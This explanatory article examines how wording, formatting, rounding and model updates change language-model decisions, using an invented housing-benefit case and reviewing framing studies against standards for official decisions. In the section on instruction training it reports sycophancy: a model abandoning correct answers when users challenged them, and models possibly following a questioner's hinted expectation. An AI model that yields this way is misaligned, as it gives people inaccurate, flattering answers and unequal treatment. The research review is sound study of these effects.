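# How Prompt Wording Changes Language-Model Decisions, and What Public Administration Requires

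## What framing sensitivity is, and what is expected of an official decision

Framing sensitivity is a change in a language model's decision caused by how someone presents a case, while the relevant facts stay the same. The idea comes from psychology, where decades of experiments have shown that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described in different words. The effect is mostly a nuisance in casual chatbot use, but it matters more in a public office, because a benefits service or a licensing board has to treat people in the same situation alike, explain its decisions to them, and leave a record that a reviewer can check. An office that uses a language model for this work needs to know how much the model's answers depend on wording.

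A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. In an office, this consists of the standing instructions, the case material and the question. The model receives the facts of a case and their wording together, as one string of text.

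Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model selects each token. According to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), the model makes a weighted random draw among the tokens, and at temperature zero it should always pick the most likely one. Suppose "refuse" has a probability of 0.55 and "grant" 0.45. At temperature one, repeated runs give the two words in roughly those proportions. At 0.5, the share of "refuse" rises to about 60%, and at zero, every run should give "refuse". Some suppliers no longer offer this control. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that users cannot set the temperature for GPT-5, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for Claude 5 Sonnet.

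### One file, five ways for the answer to change

The following housing-benefit file and regulation are invented. Ms Lind rents a flat for 640 euros a month. She lost her job on 3 March and applied for housing benefit on 9 June, 98 days later. She spent eleven of those days in hospital. The regulation lets the office pay benefit for the time before the application if the applicant "had good cause for the delay". A caseworker gives the model the file and the regulation and asks it to answer either "backdate" or "refuse".

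| Source of variation | What changes in Ms Lind's case |
|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Nothing. The caseworker submits the identical prompt on Monday and again on Thursday. |
| Format effect | The options read "A: backdate, B: refuse" in one prompt and the reverse in the other, or the dates stand in a list instead of a sentence. |
| Paraphrase effect | "Did she have good cause for applying late?" becomes "Was there good cause for her late application?" |
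| Framing | "She was in hospital for 11 of the 98 days" becomes "She was out of hospital for 87 of the 98 days". |
| Change of model version | Nothing in the prompt. A newer model now answers it. |

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove run-to-run variation. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic. When the company replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool that tests repeated prompts separately from reworded ones, describes temperature zero as deterministic. The rule for selecting each word is deterministic, but on this evidence the output of an ordinary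 server is not. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time.

Different text need not mean a different decision, though. The Feynman answers were identical for their first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny numerical differences can change the selected token when the two top scores are nearly equal. The decision itself could therefore change on a file where "backdate" and "refuse" have almost the same score.

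Format effects are easy to overlook because the changes look minor. A model may favour whichever option comes first, regardless of its content. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Framing Matters* by making a copy of each of their 24,070 test scenarios with the option labels swapped.

Paraphrase and framing are harder to tell apart. A paraphrase keeps both meaning and emphasis. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models that read medical images, paraphrases "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly?" as "Does this show an enlarged heart?" Framing keeps the facts but changes the emphasis. The second version of Ms Lind's sentence adds no information, since anyone can calculate the 87 days from the 11, but it draws attention to the time in which she could have applied rather than to her illness. If she had spent sixty days in hospital, the facts themselves would be different, and a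 different answer might be right.

Not every reframing passes such a clear test. Hwang and colleagues treat "a post with harmful ideology", "a post unsafe for people" and "a contested idea raising an open debate" as the same facts seen through different values. A lawyer could fairly object that the three phrases assert different things. According to their software checks and human raters, the rewritten cases preserved the facts well, but that finding rests on judgement rather than calculation.

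Their results do show why a study of framing needs a paraphrase baseline. On three small open models, retelling a scenario in value-laden terms changed 36.3% to 47.2% of decisions, depending on the model, while plain paraphrase changed 18.0% to 21.5%. Making one option more vivid changed 8.6% to 17.4%, but paraphrase alone changed 11.3% to 18.5% in the same comparison. Without the baseline, a reader would have attributed to vividness changes that paraphrase alone produces.

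A change of model version can alter the answer even if the office keeps its prompt exactly the same. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists differences from the previous model that customers will notice without changing their code. For example, a request that doesn't specify the effort setting, which governs how much the model reasons before answering, now runs at medium, whereas Claude Opus 5 ran it at high. The office can stay with an old version only until the provider shuts it down. OpenAI gives 1 April 2027 as the shutdown date for a version of GPT-5.1 whose name includes the date 13 November 2025, less than seventeen months earlier. If Ms Lind's appeal came up after such a shutdown, the office could no longer run the original prompt on the original model.

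### The disease problem of 1981

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the best-known demonstration of framing in people in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A and 28% chose B.

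A second group, of 155 people, read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Programme D carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people would. This time 22% chose the certain outcome and 78% chose the gamble. Yet C is equivalent to A, and D to B, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The expected number of survivors is 200 in all four programmes.

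Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, which the words "saved" and "die" set here, and each additional gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. If *v* is the value a person puts on an outcome, saving 200 lives feels more than a third as good as saving 600, or *v*(200) > ⅓ *v*(600), so people prefer the sure rescue to the gamble. Similarly, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, or *v*(−400) < ⅔ *v*(−600), so people prefer the gamble to the sure loss. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this sketch leaves out.

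A cautious person can defend choosing A, and a bold person can defend choosing D. It is hard to defend a preference for certainty that becomes a preference for risk when the verb changes. "The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" compares this reversal to two mountains whose relative height seems to change as the viewer moves. Students, university faculty and physicians all showed the reversal, so professional training does not reliably prevent it.

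Language models can show shifts at least as large. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested eight families of models on two versions of a voting game. Option A was safe, while option B killed those who chose it unless enough others chose it too. One version stressed the individual's survival, and the other mentioned that everyone would survive if most people chose B. Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 answers to the first version and in 39 of 40 to the second. Grok models moved only from 14 to 21, which was not statistically significant. The evidence is limited in places, with five trials per model and wording, and the two versions are not perfectly equivalent because the second does not specify what happens in an exact tie. A survival game is also very different from deciding a benefit case under a regulation.

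### Counting changed decisions

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision differs between two presentations of the same facts. If an office runs 100 files through a model in one wording and then in another, and 12 decisions change, the flip rate is 12%.

The overall approval rate can hide decisions that change with the wording. Suppose the first wording produces 60 grants and 40 refusals, and the second turns six of the grants into refusals and six of the refusals into grants. The total is still 60 grants, although twelve people received an answer that depended on the phrasing. The gap between two approval rates can never be larger than the flip rate, but it can be far smaller. Totals can also hide changes between identical runs. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, three identical runs of GPT-5 each succeeded about 96% of the time, yet the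 number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

An office can measure flips without first settling the right answer to each file. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) defines one such measure for sensitivity to rephrasing. But it does not separate good changes from bad. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that, when users challenged an answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. Both would count equally in a single flip rate. Where the law allows only one outcome, each flip on a two-way decision means that one of the two answers was wrong, but the rate does not show which.

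Not every flip comes from the wording. If the office resubmits the same prompt and 5 of the 100 decisions change, it cannot attribute all 12 flips to the new phrasing. Hwang and colleagues dealt with this by sampling each case several times and taking the majority answer.

### What an official decision has to satisfy

*The European Code of Good Administrative Behaviour*, in the European Ombudsman's 2015 edition, gives a very good account of what people ordinarily expect from officials. The code is not legally binding and addresses only the EU's own institutions, so Ms Lind's local office would look first to national law. Under the code, people in the same situation should receive similar treatment, and any difference must rest on "the objective relevant features of the particular case". Officials should weigh the relevant factors and exclude irrelevant ones. A decision that may harm someone's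 interests must state the facts and the legal basis, and "brief or vague grounds" are not enough. Departures from normal practice need written reasons, and departments must keep adequate records.

By that standard, the number of days Ms Lind spent in hospital is relevant to her case, but whether the caseworker wrote "11 days in" or "87 days out" is not. Wording can influence human officials too, as the physicians in the 1981 study suggest, so it is fairer to compare language models with real offices than with perfect ones.

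Repeatability, correctness and explainability are properties of a decision system that are easy to confuse. Repeatability means that the same office gets the same decision again when it uses the same prompt, model and file. Correctness means that the decision follows from the law and the facts. Explainability means that the office can show which facts and which rule led to the decision, in a form that a reviewer can check.

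A system's decisions can be correct, repeatable or explainable without being all three. A rules engine is conventional software that applies written conditions to entered facts and always returns the same result for the same facts. If someone has typed in the wrong income limit, it will refuse Ms Lind every time and report precisely which condition she failed, so the decision is repeatable and explainable but wrong. A language model that reaches the right answer in nine runs out of ten is usually correct but not repeatable. Even a model that reaches the right answer every time may give fluent reasons that nobody can show had anything to do with the result.

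Repeatability also does not guarantee that a decision will stay the same when the prompt is reworded. A model can return "backdate" on every run of one prompt and "refuse" on every run of a reworded version, and still pass any test that only resubmits identical text.

### Where the wording enters

Several people write the wording that reaches the model. The office writes the standing instructions once, and they apply to every file. A phrase such as "be alert to unjustified claims" could push all decisions in one direction, so that applicants are treated equally but under a standard no legislator chose. Caseworkers also phrase their questions differently. If one official asks whether Ms Lind had good cause and a colleague asks whether anything prevented her from applying sooner, two applicants with the same history may get different answers because different officials handled their files.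 A fixed template for the question can remove most of this variation.

The applicant's own account is difficult to standardise. Ms Lind might write that an ambulance took her away and she came home too weak to read her post, or she might write "inpatient 11 days, see attached". Someone with an adviser will probably write a better letter than someone working in a second language. The office cannot simply impose a standard wording, because applicants have a right to put their case in their own words, and a vivid letter may contain a fact that the terse one leaves out. Being too weak to read the post, for example, bears directly on good cause. If the office first has a model condense each letter into neutral prose, the wording of the summary can also affect the decision, and that wording again comes from a language model.

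## Why equivalent wordings can produce different answers

Suppose Ms Lind's caseworker asks the model for a single word, "approve" or "deny". The program cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a long list of numbers, called a vector, which also encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then updates each token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector at the end of the prompt, known as the hidden state, thus comes to include information from everything earlier in the prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, including "approve" and "deny", and turns the scores into probabilities.

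"Did she have good cause for applying late?" and "Was there good cause for her late application?" consist of different tokens, so the model starts its calculation with different numbers. Training tends to give similar sentences similar results, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the two hidden states will be the same. A rules engine avoids this problem because an official types "98" into a field for the number of days, and the phrasing is not part of the calculation.

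### How a small shift reverses a close case

Let *d* be the score for "approve" minus the score for "deny". Leaving all other words aside, the probability of "approve" is

*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If the scores are equal, *d* is zero and each answer has a probability of 50%. Temperature divides *d*, so a low temperature exaggerates any lead one answer has. The table shows, for three invented files at temperature one, the effect of a rewording that lowers *d* by 0.8.

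| *d* before | "Approve" before | *d* after | "Approve" after | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | −0.4 | 40% | changes to "deny" |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.2 | 55% | stays "approve" |
| 4.0 | 98% | 3.2 | 96% | stays "approve" |

A rewording changes the likelier answer only if it shifts the model toward the other answer by more than the current lead. If the shift is about the same for every file, the closest cases will therefore flip most often. Clear cases can also receive a different answer when the model draws its answers at random. In the bottom row, the chance of a refusal rises from 1.8% to 3.9%, which would mean about 210 more refusals in 10,000 such files.

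The effect of a rewording varies from file to file. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), tested four models and found that one template was rarely the best or worst for all examples. The interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability within examples on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks. An office that finds a wording that works well on ten files can't assume it will work well on the eleventh.

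Rewording can also shift a model's probabilities by a large amount. Hwang and colleagues classified flips by whether the change in probability was large or small. They describe the threshold as 30 percentage points, although the formula in their main text gives 15. About 96% of the flips caused by value-laden retelling were large on their Mistral model, as were 77% on Qwen. Shifts of that size can reverse decisions that were not close, so checking only near-ties could miss them.

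### The Taylor-expansion account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain where the shifts come from. They treat the model as a smooth mathematical function that takes a hidden state and returns the logarithm of the probability of a given next token. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates such a function near a point by a straight slope. If **h**₀ and **h**₁ are the hidden states for two equivalent prompts, the change in log probability is approximately the gradient at **h**₀ (the direction and steepness of the slope) multiplied by the difference Δ**h** = **h**₁ − **h**₀. A standard inequality then gives an upper limit:

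|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δ**h**‖

This is like walking on a hillside, where a short step changes your height by at most the steepness times the length of the step. If either factor were close to zero, the two wordings would give almost the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates with the same meaning. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient fell, but not by enough to stop the limit from rising. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class mostly moved closer together until the final stage. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they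 spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

The measurements are useful, but they don't fully support the conclusion. A high upper limit allows a large change in probability but doesn't show that one happens. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their linear approximation may introduce errors. It holds only for small differences, so it is least reliable in the late layers, where the differences are largest. The comparison with image vectors is also flawed. Liu and Chu scaled those vectors to equal length before measuring distances, but the language model's distance of 70 is impossible between vectors scaled this way. Some of the growth in the language model's distances could therefore come from the vectors getting longer.

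In their most direct test, the researchers replaced one prompt's hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt partway through the network, then let the model continue. On a Qwen model, the log probability of the correct answer differed between wordings by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, so one wording typically made the correct answer about twelve times as probable as the other did. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06 and three quarters of the way to 0.73. The effect of wording clearly passes through the hidden state. But replacing one prompt's state with the other's is almost guaranteed to reduce the difference somewhat, and a later replacement leaves less computation in which the two can diverge. The experiment does not show why the states differ, so the idea that models are sensitive to wording because they fail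 to group equivalent prompts is still a conjecture.

It is also unclear how much of the twelvefold difference would affect a decision. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the options, so the model may begin its reply with an option letter after the first kind and with an ordinary sentence after the second. That would raise or lower the probability of all the letters together. Adding the same amount to the scores for "approve" and "deny" changes neither *d* nor the decision. The same doubt applies to Liu and Chu's finding that in most models the template explained more of the variation in scores than the question did.

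In most tests comparing kinds of edits, typing errors moved the model's hidden state furthest, followed by faults in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by replacing words with synonyms. A likely reason is that a misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens. The effect of misspellings could matter for applicants who write in a second language, although the tests measured movement in the hidden state, not whether answers changed.

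### Where in the network the choice changes

Hwang and colleagues looked for the layers at which framing begins to affect the choice. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into scores, which are technically called logits. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the same conversion to the hidden states at earlier layers to get the scores the model would have produced had it stopped there. At each layer, they calculated how much the framing had changed the lead of the model's original choice, and compared cases where the choice flipped with cases where it did not.

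The flipped and unflipped cases barely differed in the early layers. They separated in the middle to late layers, most sharply in about the last five. When the framing stressed short-term consequences for one option and long-term consequences for the other, the gap reached about 0.25 on Llama and about 1.0 on Qwen. Value-laden retelling started to have a modest effect around the middle of the network, earlier than the other framings did.

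The researchers sorted the cases by whether the final answer changed, so some separation at the end is inevitable. The layer where the separation begins is more informative, though uncertain, because the logit lens uses the final layer's conversion, which may not suit the hidden states of early layers. A flat line in the early layers could mean that framing has no effect there or that the logit lens can't detect the effect.

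The researchers also recorded which words gained most in score, and found a different signature for each kind of framing:

- Time framing raised words of urgency, such as "immediate" and "instantly" on Mistral.
- Vivid description raised "tie" and "tied" on Llama, and words such as "escape" and "silent" on Mistral.
- Value-laden retelling raised scattered word fragments with no obvious theme.

Hwang and colleagues interpret "tie" as a sign of ambivalence, but their prompt listed "tie" as an allowed answer, so its appearance may have little to do with vividness. The urgency words are more convincing because they match what the framing emphasised. Editing the hidden state 60% to 70% of the way through the network reduced flips, which provides some causal evidence. The value-laden framing had the strongest effect on decisions, but its signature is too diffuse to explain much.

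These results are compatible with the steady growth in distance that Liu and Chu observed. Two hidden states can be far apart in ways that don't affect the choice, and the logit lens measures only the part of the difference that changes one option's lead over the other.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

The reasons identical prompts can produce different answers are much better established. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores depend on an enormous number of additions, and doing them in a different order can change the last digits of the scores.

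The order depends on how many requests are processed together because, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the processor divides up its sums differently for groups of different sizes. Ms Lind's prompt might run alone on Monday and alongside thirty others on Thursday, although the content of the other requests does not enter hers. Many engineers thought that the order varied because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times, and Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he had been led to believe this too. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a test by Thinking Machines Lab, which ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

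The company's replacement routines add numbers in the same order whatever the group size, an approach known as batch-invariant inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers have since built this approach into SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

Rounding rarely changes a token. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, ran five open models with different group sizes and found a changed token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. In four of the models, at least 94% of these changes were swaps between the two highest-scoring tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reports 62 changes in 32,640 steps on a very small Qwen model, all where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. A separate run of the same length gives strong evidence that rounding causes the changes. The coarsest number format produced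 320 changes, one with finer rounding produced 45, and the still finer 32-bit format produced none.

Even in the coarsest format, 99.9% of the disturbances changed the gap between the top two scores by no more than 0.375. If the same held for the office's model, such disturbances would almost never change the one-word answer for a file with a lead of 0.4. The rewording in the table above would reverse that answer. The risk is greater when the model writes out its reasoning before it decides, because each token is another chance for a near-tie, and once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. In the same study, before any corrective training, 53.8% of generated answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere depending on whether the model processed the problems alone or in groups of 32.

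A quick check can miss the problem. The Qwen model showed no variation for texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, more than half of the steps showed numerical disturbance for groups of 8 or 16. An office that tested only 512-token files would wrongly conclude that its system was deterministic.

Answers can also vary with the equipment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results at temperature zero varied across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and group size. A provider could also alter the model, the number format or the hidden template around the prompt without changing the product's name, and temperature zero offers no protection against such a silent update. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open models have performed differently at different providers,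 which is consistent with differences of this kind but does not establish how often they occur. An office could not tell from a single changed answer whether the cause was a silent update or rounding.

### What instruction training adds

After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on human judgements of which response is better. According to research that Sadrieh reviews, this training improves average performance but leaves much of the model's sensitivity to phrasing in place. In the Llama-2-chat family, the standard deviation of performance across prompts was slightly higher in the model with 70 billion parameters (0.156) than in the one with 7 billion (0.133). Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

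Sadrieh's experiments suggest that one reason is conflict between phrasings during training. When training included several phrasings of the same task, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the model's adjustable values. Averaging these pushes cancelled about a fifth of their size. In fully retrained models, training methods that resolved the conflicts nearly halved the variability within examples, which supports this explanation, at least for this stage of training.

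*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* cites calibration studies showing that instruction training can also make a model overconfident. In the earlier formula, an overconfident model has a larger *d* than the evidence justifies. Its answers would flip less often without being more correct, and a probability of 98% would be weak evidence that the case is legally clear.

Models may also pick up cues about what the asker wants. A caseworker who writes "Does she have any excuse for waiting 98 days?" seems to expect a refusal. Noticing such hints is helpful in ordinary conversation, and human raters may well reward responses that take them into account, but the caseworker's expectations should not influence Ms Lind's benefit. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, for example, one model abandoned correct answers after users challenged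 them. But an open challenge is much stronger than a slanted question, and the experiment does not prove that instruction training causes models to yield to either.

Cues of this kind could explain some of the flips that Hwang and colleagues found. They rejected rewritten scenarios that openly recommended an option, yet one that received full marks for quality contains the sentence "The weight of this existential threat is now undeniable." A model could easily take this as a hint about the expected answer. Their experiment cannot show whether the model took such a hint or simply responded to the emphasis. A follow-up could keep the slanted text but tell the model that a computer had chosen the wording at random. If most of the flips disappeared, that would suggest the model had been responding to what the writer seemed to want.

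## Controlled experiments that find large wording effects

The early findings on wording date from 2022 to 2024 and concern test scores more than decisions. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) showed that reordering the worked examples in a prompt could take a model from near the best known results to little better than guessing. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that changing only formatting, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, moved a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Developers have since replaced the models in these papers several times.

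Later experiments look at decisions, and most use the same design. Researchers write two versions of a case, give both to the same model and keep everything else constant. If the answers differ more than they do between identical runs, the change in the text caused the difference. An office can't easily get such evidence from its past decisions, because files that differ in wording usually differ in facts too.

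The design doesn't show how often real files differ in this way, because the researchers choose how much to change the wording. If a slanted retelling flips 40% of decisions but only 5% of real files are that slanted, about 2% of decisions would depend on the slant. The 5% is invented, and none of the experiments below measures the real figure. The design also works only if the facts stay the same, and in several of these studies they may not.

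### The FRAGILE benchmark

Hwang and colleagues built the FRAGILE set of test cases for *Framing Matters*. Its 24,070 base cases consist of 15,736 conflicts between social roles, 6,725 US Supreme Court cases, 1,156 moral dilemmas and 453 medical triage decisions, in which the model chooses whom to treat first. Each case has two options, and the model must answer with a single label and no reasoning. The model answers each case ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the majority answer counts as its decision.

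The framings are the value-laden retelling, time framing and vivid description introduced earlier. The researchers created the paraphrase baseline by translating the text into another language and back, which changes the words without favouring either option.

Hwang and colleagues first recorded the model's choice, then wrote the framing to favour the alternative. Their flip rate therefore measures how often the model changes its answer when the wording is designed to oppose it. In real files, the wording would sometimes favour the answer the model was going to give anyway, and the answer would not change. The gap between the flip rates for framings and paraphrases also reflects this design, since the paraphrases favoured neither option.

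The conference abstract *FRAGILE* (2026) reports a headline average flip rate of 28.6% across "diverse architectures". However, 28.6% is the overall rate for one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The rate was 21.9% for Mistral and 32.3% for Qwen, so the average across the three models is 27.6%. The discrepancy is small, but the main results all come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models. An office that wants to keep its files on its own computers might well choose a model of this size, though.

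The Supreme Court cases come closest to official decisions. The model read an account of the dispute and ruled for either the petitioner, who brought the case to the Court, or the respondent. The table shows the share of rulings that changed, with the paraphrase rate in brackets where Hwang and colleagues list one.

| Framing | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini Flash 2.5 Lite |
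|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden retelling | 39.9% (18.5%) | 41.5% (25.0%) | 49.2% (19.5%) | 32.4% | 37.0% |
| Time framing | 23.6% (21.0%) | 23.1% (18.2%) | 27.2% (19.8%) | 14.8% | 28.8% |
| Vivid description | 8.5% (15.2%) | 8.3% (8.8%) | 9.6% (7.8%) | 0.8% | 3.4% |

Value-laden retelling changed the three open models' rulings more often than paraphrase did, by 16 to 30 percentage points. Time framing added only 3 to 7 points, and vivid description added almost nothing. The last two columns have no paraphrase rates, but vivid description changed only 0.8% of GPT-4o-mini's rulings, so its answers to these cases must be fairly steady, and the 32.4% is hard to dismiss as noise.

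The paraphrase rates may worry an office more than the headline result. Simply back-translating the scenario, with no attempt to slant it, changed between a fifth and a quarter of the rulings. Some of these cases were close to a tie, though. On Llama, 12.0 of the 18.5 points came from flips in which the model's probabilities barely moved, and some of those rulings might have flipped in a fresh set of ten draws without any rewording.

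The court results are harder to apply to real adjudication for two reasons. Language models turned the court records into two-option scenarios, so even the "original" version was a model's account of the dispute. Hwang and colleagues also report accuracy only for triage and role conflict, so it isn't clear whether the framing moved rulings towards or away from what the Court decided.

The appendices extend the test to other models. Three further open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had an average flip rate of 27.3% across all domains. Among the closed models, value-laden retelling changed 30.5% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions and 40.6% of Gemini's. The reported rate for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters is 86.1%. However, the four outcome categories in the table that gives this rate total 142% instead of 100%, and some entries seem to have been swapped between the results with and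 without the researchers' proposed remedy. Until someone corrects the table, it is poor evidence about larger models.

### Rewrites that changed more than the emphasis

The software check for lost or added facts gave the rewritten cases an average score between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5, depending on the framing. But a rewrite could pass with a score of 3, which allowed one or two peripheral details to be added or removed. Three annotators with linguistics backgrounds rated a sample, and their ranking agreed with the software's least closely on factual preservation of all the criteria. Whether a detail is peripheral also depends on the rule being applied.

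Some of the examples that received full marks are questionable. In one role-conflict case, a judge learns of a new ruling while instructing a jury. The original reads "You must stop immediately", but in the vivid version the judge has already halted mid-sentence, which turns a duty to stop into a completed act. In another case, an official can spend money on a community's "immediate needs", and the long-term version changes this to "enduring needs". Emergency food and lasting food security are different purposes, and a grant scheme could easily fund one and exclude the other.

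The same problem affects the largest effects in the benchmark. Time framing changed 55% to 79% of triage decisions on the three main models, and more than 60% on both closed models. But triage depends largely on urgency, so if one option describes what will happen to a patient right away and the other describes effects months from now, the first patient may need treatment sooner. A model that changes its choice could be responding to a relevant fact added by the rewrite. The triage results are therefore weaker evidence about framing than their size suggests, while the results for the value-laden court cases depend on how fairly each retelling treated the dispute.

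### Two descriptions of the same vote

Wang and Zhang have expanded the voting game described earlier to cover 82 models from 11 families, with 20 trials per wording for each model. Models chose the risky option B in 70 of 1,640 answers (4.3%) when the prompt stressed individual survival, and in 1,128 of 1,640 (68.8%) when it mentioned everyone surviving.

Grok models barely responded to the wording in the draft, but in the larger sample their answers for B rose from 2 of 60 to 41 of 60. Mistral models went from none to all 60. DeepSeek models changed least, from 15 to 21.

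Wang and Zhang use a table of outcomes to show that the prompts are logically equivalent, but the wording differs in more than the missing rule for ties. The first prompt includes the sentence "If you choose option A, you will survive." In the second, those who chose B will die if most people choose A, and the reader has to infer that the others live. The first prompt also requires every living human to vote, while the second doesn't specify who takes part.

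A more basic problem is that the danger of choosing B depends on what other people choose. A reader whose prompt advertises universal survival through B might reasonably expect other readers to choose B, which makes B safer. The wording would then be evidence about the other voters, and responding to it would not be an error. Ms Lind's entitlement to housing benefit doesn't depend on how strangers interpret her file, so this reasoning would not justify letting the wording affect her case. The experiment shows that a few sentences can reverse the answers of models from many developers, but it is weak evidence that those models fail to recognise identical facts.

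### Chances of success and chances of failure

Probabilities allow a stricter test, because anyone can check by subtraction that two descriptions match. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, covering health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each, a person is considering a step such as a treatment or an investment. The gain version gives, for example, a 60% chance of a favourable outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance of not achieving it. Two people reviewed all the scenarios to make sure that nothing else favoured either answer.

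Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". They gave different answers to the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). GPT-4o-mini's answers changed most often, in 63.3% of comparisons, while the other models ranged from 21.6% to 33.4%.

Answers reversed directly between "yes" and "no" in only 42 comparisons (0.63%). The most common change, in 1,301 comparisons, was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. In another 681, "yes" became "uncertain". Reporting the 32.4% together with the 0.63% avoids making the models seem either erratic or almost immune to wording.

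The more relevant figure depends on how an office handles "uncertain" answers. If it sends those cases to a caseworker, the phrasing of a probability would determine whether someone gets a human decision or an automatic refusal. If the office allows only "yes" or "no", neither figure applies, because the study doesn't show which of the two answers the uncertain cases would get.

Zhang and colleagues also measured run-to-run variation, which many framing studies omit. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in conversational language and ran each version three times on three models. Answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons between identical prompts and 34.3% of comparisons between gain and loss versions of the same scenario, so run-to-run variation alone can't explain the framing effect.

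The framing mattered most when success was unlikely. The models also rated the risk of each step on a five-point scale. The loss version raised the rating by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, and by 0.11 points when it was 80%.

The facts are as close to identical as they can be in an experiment of this kind, but the scenarios have no correct answer. Most don't specify how much risk the person is willing to accept, so a cautious "no" and a hopeful "yes" could both be reasonable, as in the disease problem of 1981. A benefits regulation usually leaves less room for personal preference, and the study can't show whether models would be equally inconsistent when a rule determines the answer.

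### Leading questions and negated questions

An experiment can also keep the case file the same and change only the question. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters this way, using short texts from law, finance and medicine. In one text, a person wants to sue a national chain in a small claims court and asks which office to name. According to legal experts, this is a question about courts. Some prompts suggest that answer, and others suggest a wrong one, such as "consumer".

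The suggestion had a large effect on some models, even when they could choose among four categories. Mistral 7B was right 87.9% of the time when the question named the correct category and 27.5% when it named a wrong one. For Llama 70B, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%. Wrong suggestions generally affected larger models less than smaller ones from the same family. The caseworker's question about "any excuse" for Ms Lind's delay would give a model a similar hint.

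Kim and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, which gives credit for a text only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was between 52.4% and 61.0%, but no model answered every version correctly for any text. With four categories, models answered every version correctly for between 1.4% and 35.2% of texts.

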